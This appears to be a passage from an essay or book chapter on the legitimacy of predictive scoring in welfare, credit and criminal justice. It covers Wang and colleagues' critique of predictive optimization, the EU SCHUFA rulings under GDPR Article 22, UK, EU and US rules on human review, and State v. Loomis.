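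- **Imitating human judgement.** A model learns to reproduce past decisions, such as the marks that teachers gave to essays. It may learn that good essays tend to use sophisticated words, and then give a high mark to an incoherent essay that is full of them.
- **Learning a rule from outcomes.** A model finds whatever criteria best predict an outcome, and the institution bases its decisions on the predictions. Ruth's score works this way.

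When a legislature writes a rule, somebody has to propose counting irregular hours against a claimant. Others can object that bakery staff don't choose their shifts, and the legislature may decide to ignore irregular hours even though they predict overpayments. This debate gives even people who would have voted against the rule a reason to accept it. When a model learns the rule from outcomes, irregular hours count to the extent that they improve the prediction. The managers may have debated which outcome to predict without ever discussing whether bakery staff deserve more suspicion.

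Many US states limit car insurers' use of "extraordinary life circumstances", such as a death in the family, even though such events may predict claims. An insurer fitting a model only for accuracy would have no reason to leave them out.

Debate can also produce poor rules. The chapter describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. The authorities rarely stated their reasons. A modeller has to state exactly what the model should predict, so critics can challenge that choice.

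But managers may be unable to state their goals first. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes up Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that administrators can't rank values in the abstract, and that they learn how much speed matters compared with accuracy by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan therefore suggests that people may need to debate goals while they build and test a model. Ruth's agency could build several versions, look at whom each one flags, and only then decide what it wants to predict. That would restore some of the missing debate, but it would take time, and managers would have to be willing to reject the most accurate version.

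### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a general case against learning rules from outcomes. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Software that picks streets for police patrols falls outside the definition because it doesn't make decisions about individuals. Ruth's score is a borderline case, since it estimates whether the agency has already overpaid her, but most of the criticisms apply to it too.

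They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study. The eight systems predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of school, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life-insurance risk. Wang and colleagues checked each for seven flaws:

- An accurate prediction may not show which action would help.
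- The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people whom the institution scores. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS had 137 inputs but was about as accurate as a simple model with two.
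- Errors fall unequally on different groups. If reoffending is more common in one group than another, a calibrated score can't ensure equal false positive rates.
- People struggle to challenge decisions, and proper explanations and appeals use up the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, which gave them less reason to protect their kidneys.

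Wang and colleagues report evidence of every flaw in every system they examined. They argue that the flaws arise from the modelling process and that technical fixes can't remove them, so new systems will probably have them too. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system that doesn't deliver them fails a minimum condition of legitimacy.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate. This puts the burden on developers to show that a system overcomes the flaws the paper identifies, rather than on critics to show case by case that it doesn't. A developer could still meet that burden, and it is lighter when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday advert.

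### Does the presumption follow?

Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws, and 34 of their 56 judgements rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as research on a similar system. These include all seven judgements about the life-insurance system. Wang and colleagues blame the gaps in evidence partly on secretive developers, which seems fair. But they also drew the flaws from past controversies, and each flaw can be trivial or severe. For example, almost every measurement differs a little from what people want to measure. Finding all seven flaws in all eight systems shows that they are common, but not that each is bad enough to make a system unacceptable.

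The claim that the flaws are inherent is also partly true by definition. Wang and colleagues recommend estimating the effects of actions, using simpler models and adding oversight, but they say that each change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization. A system without the flaws might therefore no longer count as predictive optimization. Whatever its system is called, Ruth's agency can answer two of the objections by testing its reminders in a trial and giving claimants proper hearings. The objections about unequal errors and the unpredictability of people's lives will remain.

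Those problems would also remain if the agency got rid of its model:

| Flaw | Do written rules share it? | Do officials using their own judgement share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction doesn't show what helps | Yes, since agencies seldom test their rules | Often, though an official can ask what this person needs |
| Recorded outcome isn't the real goal | Less, since a rule can serve several goals | Less, though officials learn from the same records |
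| Past cases differ from present ones | Yes, until somebody amends the rule | Yes, but an official may notice the change |
| Outcomes are hard to predict | Yes, if the rule relies on a prediction | Yes: people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS |
| Errors fall unequally | Yes | Yes, and they are harder to measure |
| Decisions are hard to challenge | Less, if people can read the rule | It depends on whether the official gives honest reasons |
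| People adapt to the test | Yes | Yes, as anyone who has prepared for an interview knows |

So the seven flaws don't by themselves favour discretion. Wang and colleagues think a system with these flaws may still be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either keeps the flaws or causes other serious harm.

Their conclusion about the burden of proof is stronger than their claim that the category is distinctively bad. The agency should have to produce the evidence because it chose the system, has the data and can run tests, while Ruth had no say in the choice, lacks the data and cannot run tests. The same reasoning applies to the agency's old manual and to its caseworkers' hunches. A learned score still deserves extra scrutiny, because perhaps nobody debated its criteria and because a mistake in one model affects everyone it scores, whereas different caseworkers make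 different mistakes.

Stone and Mittelstadt worry instead that a focus on accuracy, fairness and efficiency may suggest that a developer who achieves all three has earned the power to decide. Wang and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, so the two positions are compatible. An agency needs both a good model and the authority to decide.

Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues in a later essay that researchers have focused too much on fairness between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and many researchers responded by studying such disparities. Narayanan asks what people would think if ProPublica had found no disparity. They could still object to jailing somebody for a crime he hasn't committed, or to giving him no good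 way to challenge the prediction.

Hiring software shows the danger of auditing only for bias. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its software predicts job performance. Journalists found that one tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that favoured bookshelves equally for every race and sex could pass a bias audit. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with making some companies fix discriminatory systems, but thinks it has been much less successful at getting them to provide explanations and appeals.

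### The rule-of-law case for binding

There is also an old and respectable argument for binding officials to rules. People should be able to learn the rules in advance and plan around them. Officials should treat similar people alike and have little room to favour their friends. When the criteria are public, voters can argue about them.

Discretion often does badly by these standards. Narayanan quotes research by Megan Stevenson showing that Kentucky's risk assessments helped white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, although Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. If the scores had bound the judges, two defendants with the same score would have got the same result whatever their county. Pruss's *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* also cites early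 Kentucky studies in which judges were more likely to override a low risk score and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black.

Long before machine learning, Congress tried to reduce "unwarranted disparity" between federal sentences. In 1984 it introduced sentencing guidelines, which included a table with 258 boxes.

But an argument for rules supports scores only to the extent that scores work like rules. Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Families can plan around a minimum age because they know when a child will reach it, but they cannot know when a model's prediction will fall below a threshold. A teenager who fails the assessment can appeal, but without an explanation she has few grounds for challenging the decision.

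They contrast this with the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, when governments gave priority to groups such as older people and healthcare workers. Age strongly predicted the risk of death, so the priorities were partly based on prediction. But healthcare workers got priority partly as a reward for putting themselves in danger, which a model of mortality couldn't have taken into account. Everyone could understand the categories and argue about them.

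Some scores come close to this. Kentucky's checklist gave 7 points for a pending case, and a defence lawyer or legislator who thought that was too many could say so. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas simple enough to work out by hand were essentially as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. An institution that wants the benefits of a rule can therefore publish a short formula and change it only at announced times, often without losing much accuracy. The weights could still come from data, but the public would get a chance to reject any of them.

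Even a good rule can't anticipate everything. Narayanan retells a story from Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, who saw a picture of a white family with a Black child and the caption "a home is not a home without a pet". She couldn't convince her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that came from the combination of picture and caption. A binding score would cause similar trouble in cases its designers didn't foresee. The rule-of-law case therefore supports making the score a firm default, but not refusing to consider exceptions.

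### What the individual can claim

The legal scholar Danielle Citron addressed part of this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US law usually offers people notice and some kind of hearing when an official decides their case, and lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule. Software can bypass both protections. A programmer who misunderstands a benefits policy in effect codes a new rule without consulting anyone, and the software may apply it to thousands of people before anybody notices. Waldman and Martin summarise Citron's proposed remedies, which include audit trails, detailed explanations, public code, testing, and teaching hearing officers that machines make mistakes.

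An audit trail could show Ruth that the agency suspended her because her employer filed a wage report late. Public code could show that the software departed from the law. But these remedies help less when a model has learned its rule from outcomes. The software may be working as its developers intended, and Ruth may object that irregular hours shouldn't count against her. A hearing officer who can only correct errors has no power to accept that argument, so somebody has to hear it when the agency chooses the model's inputs.

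Defenders of automation sometimes reply that people can't reliably explain their own decisions either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's answer, that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If she is right, the opacity of models strengthens the case for requiring reasons from institutions that use them.

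A human doesn't necessarily have to make the decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to one, because many of the usual complaints about machines apply to humans too. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and by "well-calibrated" he means due process, privacy and equality as well as the statistical property.

Michigan's experience supports some of Huq's doubts, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when an investigator had looked at them. Ruth gains nothing from a human who can't or won't change the result, but she does need someone who can consider a fact that the agency's form has no field for. Software might do this one day. Narayanan describes "street-level algorithms" that would explain decisions, handle some appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person, but in August 2025 he did not think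 they were close.

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan propose a different protection in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023). A rule that works well on average still fails some people, and they argue that a decision-maker should seriously consider whether the person it is judging is one of them. The more harm the decision could do, the more certain the decision-maker should be. Information about the individual helps, but it may leave a lot of uncertainty.

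Cen and Raghavan's proposal requires more than the agency's cost formula does. Under the formula, with a threshold of 0.8, the agency would suspend a claimant who scores 0.8 whether the estimate comes from 5,000 similar people or from 20. If it comes from 20 people, 16 of whom the agency overpaid, the true rate could plausibly be 0.65 or 0.9. Under the proposal, the agency would then have a reason to find out more before stopping the claimant's payments. The problem also extends beyond small samples. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that models of missed court dates can put defendants with the same true risk into very different risk groups.

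A right to be considered for an exception doesn't guarantee that the exception will be granted. Most people who ask for an exception to a good rule won't qualify, and an agency that granted every request would lose the advantages of having the rule.

### Proof by numbers

Legal scholars have long argued about whether statistics alone can justify a finding against someone. In a well-known puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, given here with invented numbers, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 100 bought tickets and the other 900 climbed over the fence. The organiser sues a spectator chosen at random. There is a 90% chance that the spectator didn't pay, and a civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Most people still think the court shouldn't make him pay on this evidence. They would feel differently if a guard who is right 90% of the time testified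 that she saw him climb the fence, although the chance of a mistake would be the same.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the man had bought a ticket. The guard probably wouldn't have accused him, but the number of unsold tickets would have been almost the same. They also point to incentives, since buying a ticket does nothing to protect the man from being sued if the organiser can win whether or not he paid. Judith Jarvis Thomson looked instead for a causal connection between the evidence and what the person did.

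Frederick Schauer doubts that there is a sharp line. People trust the guard because guards are usually right, which is also a statistical generalisation. Few people want courts to ignore DNA matches, whose strength depends on how rare a genetic profile is. Enoch and his co-authors can reply that a DNA test would probably have given a different result if somebody else had left the blood. Their account seems to separate good evidence from bad better than a ban on statistical evidence would, although philosophers have raised counterexamples to it.

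It also fits the Robodebt case. The Australian woman's annual income would have been A$26,000 whether she earned it before claiming benefits or while claiming them, so the total couldn't show that she had hidden anything. Similarly, Ruth's irregular hours raise her score whether or not she reports her wages correctly. Comparing her reports with her payslips would give a different result if she had misreported. The agency can reasonably use facts about groups to decide whose payslips to request, but it should have evidence that depends on what Ruth was paid and what she reported before it finds that she owes money.

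### Inspections, loans and detention

Binding is easiest to justify for inspection queues. The agency already has the authority to check claims, a 7.5-minute review does Ruth little harm, and nobody makes a finding against her until a caseworker has looked at the evidence. Requiring caseworkers to follow the queue's order also stops them from singling out people they dislike. Choosing some files by lottery, which the agency already needs to do to test its score, would spread the burden more evenly.

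This argument depends on the inspection being mild. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Its data include more about families who use public services than about those who can pay for private ones. Wang and colleagues report concerns that investigation itself makes the county more likely to remove a child, and that families who feel watched withdraw from people who could help them. Parents facing such an investigation have a much stronger claim to reasons and a hearing than someone whose wage reports are reviewed.

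A lender can bind its loan officers to a score more readily than a government can bind its officials, because it risks its own money, it refuses an opportunity rather than imposing a punishment, and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. This holds only if the lender tells applicants the main reasons for a refusal and corrects mistakes in their records. Explaining refusals needn't make the score much less accurate. FICO, which produces widely used US credit scores, found that complex models performed only slightly better than simpler ones and chose the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

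The freedom to go elsewhere is worth less if every lender uses the same score. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse only 1 reliable borrower in 100,000. If they all used the same score and threshold, they would all refuse the same 1 in 10. Real lenders fall in between, since they look at many of the same facts. The closer they get to using one score, the more each borrower's claim against them resembles Ruth's claim against the agency.

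Detention is the hardest use to justify because the defendant can't choose another court and loses his freedom at once. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detentions do such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Narayanan notes that different methods or assumptions could give a different result. But a court that binds its judges to a detention threshold still has to decide how much risk justifies detention.

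A more accurate tool wouldn't remove every objection. The guard at the rodeo reported something that had already happened, but nobody can witness a future crime. Some philosophers argue that jailing people for what they might do fails to respect them as agents who could choose not to do it. Pruss makes a related argument that if a longer sentence depends on facts unrelated to the person's past crimes, such as his income, the court is treating punishment as a way to prevent crime and not as what the offender deserves. A legislature can debate whether to change the purpose of punishment in this way, but a court shouldn't make that change by buying a risk tool.

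Yet the case for firm rules is also strong here, because defendants lose their freedom when they happen to get a strict judge. A court could get some of the benefit by requiring its judges to release anyone with a low score, without ever requiring them to detain anyone with a high one. Low-risk defendants would know what to expect, and nobody would go to jail because of a score alone. The rule would need an exception for a defendant with a low score who has threatened to kill a witness, but the prosecutor would have to prove the threat at a hearing.

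## When does the law treat a score as the decision itself?

Many legal protections against automated decisions apply only if a machine made the decision. An institution can try to avoid them by having an employee sign off on each result. If one company produces the score and another acts on it, the first can say that it only supplied information and the second that its staff decided. Courts and legislators have responded with different tests. Some depend on whether an official has the power to depart from the score, some on how much the score influenced the result, and some on how well a person reviewed it.

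### A refused loan in Germany

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

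The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that lends no money itself. It estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

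The CJEU held that a "decision" can include the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

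A loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't necessarily take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22. If low scores almost always lead to refusals, the score still plays the determining role when she writes the refusal herself. The Court was applying the law to a score that is binding in practice, even if no formal rule makes it binding.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the logic behind it, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knows, but it wouldn't have to explain the calculation to her because it hadn't decided anything. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so institutions have to comply even if nobody complains.

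The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, because SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The obvious basis for one was a German statute on scoring, but the referring court had serious doubts about the statute because it regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

### The same score at two banks

Suppose SCHUFA sends a score of 85.96% to two lenders. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with scores that low. The other also considers their income and savings, and refuses 55 of every 100. SCHUFA has done the same calculation both times, but under the Court's test it has probably made an automated decision only in the first case.

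In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot objects that this is hard to apply. The GDPR requires a credit agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but the agency can't yet know who will use the score or how, since employers and insurers use credit scores too. One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, whatever anyone later does with the score.

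The American rule seems better suited to requiring explanations than to prohibiting scores. Explaining a score that nobody acts on does little harm, but prohibiting it unless an exception applies is a bigger step, and whether that is justified depends on how the score affects people. A legislature could require an explanation of every score and apply the stricter rules only to scores that decide a case.

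Like a low override count, a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of influence, since people with low scores may also tend to have low incomes. The CJEU had no reason to address this because it relied on the German court's findings of fact.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's next major ruling on the subject arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how she had failed when her credit score was good.

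In February 2025, the Court held that the agency must describe in an understandable way the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article on a German advice site, explains that a complex formula alone doesn't satisfy this duty, but an account of how different data would have changed the result may help. An agency can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets. If the information is protected, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests.

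If an operator requires 600 points and an applicant has 580, the agency could send her a formula with 200 coefficients, which would be accurate but useless to most people. Telling her that an account one year older would have added 25 points would let her check whether the agency had recorded the right opening date. But one fewer credit enquiry might have added 30 points, and an agency that gives only one example can choose the factor that sounds most reasonable. She also wouldn't learn whether the age of an account deserves so much weight.

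German courts have asked for more detail. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth held that an agency must explain how each input affects the score and how much weight it carries (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It added that people can claim damages if opaque scoring leaves them feeling powerless. That November, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled for the woman in the SCHUFA case, finding that the agency had failed to explain the factors and weights behind her score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The ruling came more than seven years after she first complained to the data protection authority, which now had to enforce her rights.

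### Proving what happened inside a bank

An applicant who relies on the SCHUFA ruling has to prove that the score was decisive, but the bank usually has the evidence. OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, put the burden of proof on the person scored. It didn't require the agency to help, reasoning that the agency couldn't see how its customers made decisions either. That may be true, but an applicant could then lose because the only organisation with the evidence wasn't a party to the case.

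On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores, and the appeal court in Dresden had largely sided with them. The federal court set those rulings aside because Dresden hadn't established that a score had decisively influenced any particular contract. But according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, a person now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an adverse decision followed soon after. A court then presumes that the score was decisive, unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that.

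Suppose SCHUFA supplies scores for 1,000 loan applications and the banks refuse 200. The score was decisive in 140 of those cases, and in the other 60 the applicant didn't earn enough. The presumption initially favors all 200 applicants. To rebut it in the 60 cases, SCHUFA needs to find out why the banks refused. It can at least require banks to give reasons as a condition of getting scores, which an applicant cannot do. So it seems fair that SCHUFA, rather than the applicant, should bear the risk when nobody produces the evidence.

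The written reasons favour consumers more than the result suggests. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof. If a score did decide whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighted those ratings. The judges doubted whether this duty covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculated only for consumers themselves. That follows from a test of influence, since a score can't have influenced a business that never saw it.

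In Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb says the ruling gradually erodes the right to information, because people have to show a significant disadvantage before they can enforce it. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year can't use the presumption to find out whether SCHUFA is treating her fairly now. She can get a copy of her data, but she may have to be refused the mortgage before she can learn how that data is weighted.

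### Germany's new scoring law

A new German provision could remove that condition. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its methods transparently, even if no loan or tenancy has been refused. The law firm Heuking (2026) described the planned provision, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, as a response to the CJEU's 2023 ruling. It is meant to give scoring the kind of legal basis that the Wiesbaden court thought was missing. Reuters leaves open whether the new law will also lead to court cases.

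The statute that amends the Data Protection Act, published in Germany's official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), also requires banks to base credit checks on relevant and accurate information about a borrower's income, spending and other finances. Banks may not tie the pay of staff responsible for these checks to the number of applications approved. The statute's standard information form also lists a borrower's right to be told the result of a database search, immediately and free of charge, if a lender refuses credit because of it. The lender's notice would be useful evidence for anyone relying on the federal court's presumption.

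In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a scoring method that used about 250 data attributes with a simpler one that uses 12 criteria and gives up to 999 points, according to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq. People with no record of payment problems get 264 points for that criterion. Someone who settled a problem debt two years ago gets 152, which is 112 fewer. Consumers can now recalculate their scores, and they see the same score as businesses do.

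Publishing the points makes the score easier to challenge but no less binding. If a bank refused everyone below 700 points without looking at anything else, an applicant who could recalculate her 690 still couldn't change the result.

### When a reviewer doesn't count

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so institutions often argue that it doesn't apply because an employee was involved. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

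The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court wasn't persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions about drivers. Uber is appealing, so the fine doesn't yet establish what the law requires.

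Uber both ran the software and deactivated the drivers' accounts, so there was no doubt about who was responsible, and the dispute was over what its employees had done. At SCHUFA, by contrast, no employee reviewed the applicant's case, and the court had to determine whether it had been decided before it reached the bank.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to allow more automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even where a human could make them, according to PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA for fraud*. Under the amendment, an online lender could argue that automation was necessary without showing that its staff were unable to make the decision. The German federal court was still applying the existing Article 22 in October 2026.

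### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes another approach by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems even if an official makes the final decision. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

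These duties concern what reviewers are able to do. If Ruth's agency trained its caseworkers and let them override recommendations, it could meet much of the standard even if they overrode only 1 in 100, as in the Polish job centres. The Act also entitles some people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, which could help Ruth find out whether a caseworker had overridden the recommendation.

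She would have to wait, though. The duties for systems like hers were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for credit and benefits systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on whether an institution may leave such a decision to software.

### Britain's change of default

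The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

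Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A British lender that almost always followed a credit score would therefore have to explain how its employees were meaningfully involved, even if one of them had approved every refusal. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

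The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has advised that reviewers shouldn't routinely apply a system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Under this standard, a caseworker isn't meaningfully involved if she can override a score but sees only the score, or if she can read the whole file but needs a manager's permission to override and never gets it.

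Ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A precise rule, such as a minimum time per file, would be easy for an agency to follow, but a caseworker could satisfy it by looking at the screen for five minutes without considering anything. A general standard is harder to evade in that way, though it leaves agencies less sure whether they have complied.

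The British and EU rules also give institutions different incentives. In the EU, an employer or lender that can't use an exception has to involve a human before it makes the decision. In Britain, it can often automate the decision and have a human review it afterwards if the person affected asks. The British approach is cheaper and better for people who would otherwise wait weeks for a routine approval, but worse for those who don't understand that they can object or who have already lost money by the time somebody considers their case.

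### Considering a score without relying on it

The best-known American case on the subject is that of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

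In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a COMPAS risk score. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret, and that it was based on groups and not on him. The court accepted that he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed his answers, but thought it was enough that he could check the answers and dispute the resulting scores. It held that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. A score also may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. A year later, a federal court was more receptive when Houston's teachers objected to the secrecy of their scores.

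The court also required reports that contain COMPAS scores to include a written warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool scores minority offenders, and that nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population. The warning must also state that COMPAS wasn't developed for sentencing.

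It is hard to say how a judge can consider a score without letting it determine the outcome. Suppose a judge sends a defendant to prison when the reasons for prison add up to at least 50 points. The other evidence comes to 48 and the score adds 3. The score is a small part of the total, but without it the defendant would not have gone to prison. A score that may never make this difference has no effect on sentences, but one that may do so in close cases determines the outcome of those cases.

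Requiring independent support avoids some of this difficulty, because the judge must show that the sentence is defensible without the score. But several sentences may be defensible for the same crime. If four and six years are both reasonable, a judge could choose six because of the score and still justify it with the defendant's record. The chief justice emphasised in a separate opinion that the ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it, which restates the distinction without making it easier to apply.

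In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Wisconsin court found that persuasive, but the German court presumes that a score was decisive when a refusal closely follows it. The difference matters in practice because judges may sincerely misremember how much a score influenced them. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when they received recommendations, but the change was visible only when Albright compared thousands of cases.

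### The tests in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has made rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing and employment. The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to start notifying people, giving them information about the technology on request, and in many cases letting them opt out.

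An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, which was closer to the CJEU's test. Under the final version, a bank could follow a score in 97 of 100 cases and stay outside the rules, as long as a qualified employee actually analysed every file. If she only skimmed the files, the rules would apply even if she overrode the score more often.

Colorado's privacy rules divide automated processing into three kinds. Processing is "solely automated" if no human is involved, and "human involved" if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to influence the result. It is "human reviewed" if a person looks at the case but does not meet both conditions. People can opt out of solely automated and human-reviewed profiling for important decisions. A business may refuse an opt-out if the processing is human involved, but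 it must then explain the logic and the person's role.

The middle category is helpful because it names the Polish clerks' situation. They looked at each case, so it would be misleading to say no human was involved, but most had too little time to consider it. Under a law with only two categories, they have to go in one or the other, and institutions will argue for the more convenient one.

Colorado also passed a broader AI statute in 2024, which legislators revised before it took effect. The original version covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that their output assisted the decision and could change its outcome. This standard is much easier to meet than the CJEU's. A score that changed one lending decision in 50 would meet it, even if the lender did not draw strongly on the score in the other 49.

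### When officials must keep an open mind

Long before there were risk scores, courts in England and other common-law countries held that a public body with legal discretion may not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970) concerned government grants for new equipment, which officials refused for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that officials could have a policy precise enough to call a rule as long as they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

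Ruth's agency could therefore adopt a threshold as its normal practice. But it would fetter its discretion if it told caseworkers to suspend everyone who scored above the threshold, regardless of what those people sent in. A review that only reran the model would probably have the same defect, because nobody would be able to consider what Ruth had to say.

Another case, from 1970, is closer to the problem of a score bought from a vendor. A company called Lavender wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objections. A court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister was free to take his colleague's advice, but he had to decide for himself. An agency that automatically acts on a vendor's score is open to the same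 objection and has a weaker defence, since the agriculture minister had at least considered Lavender's land.

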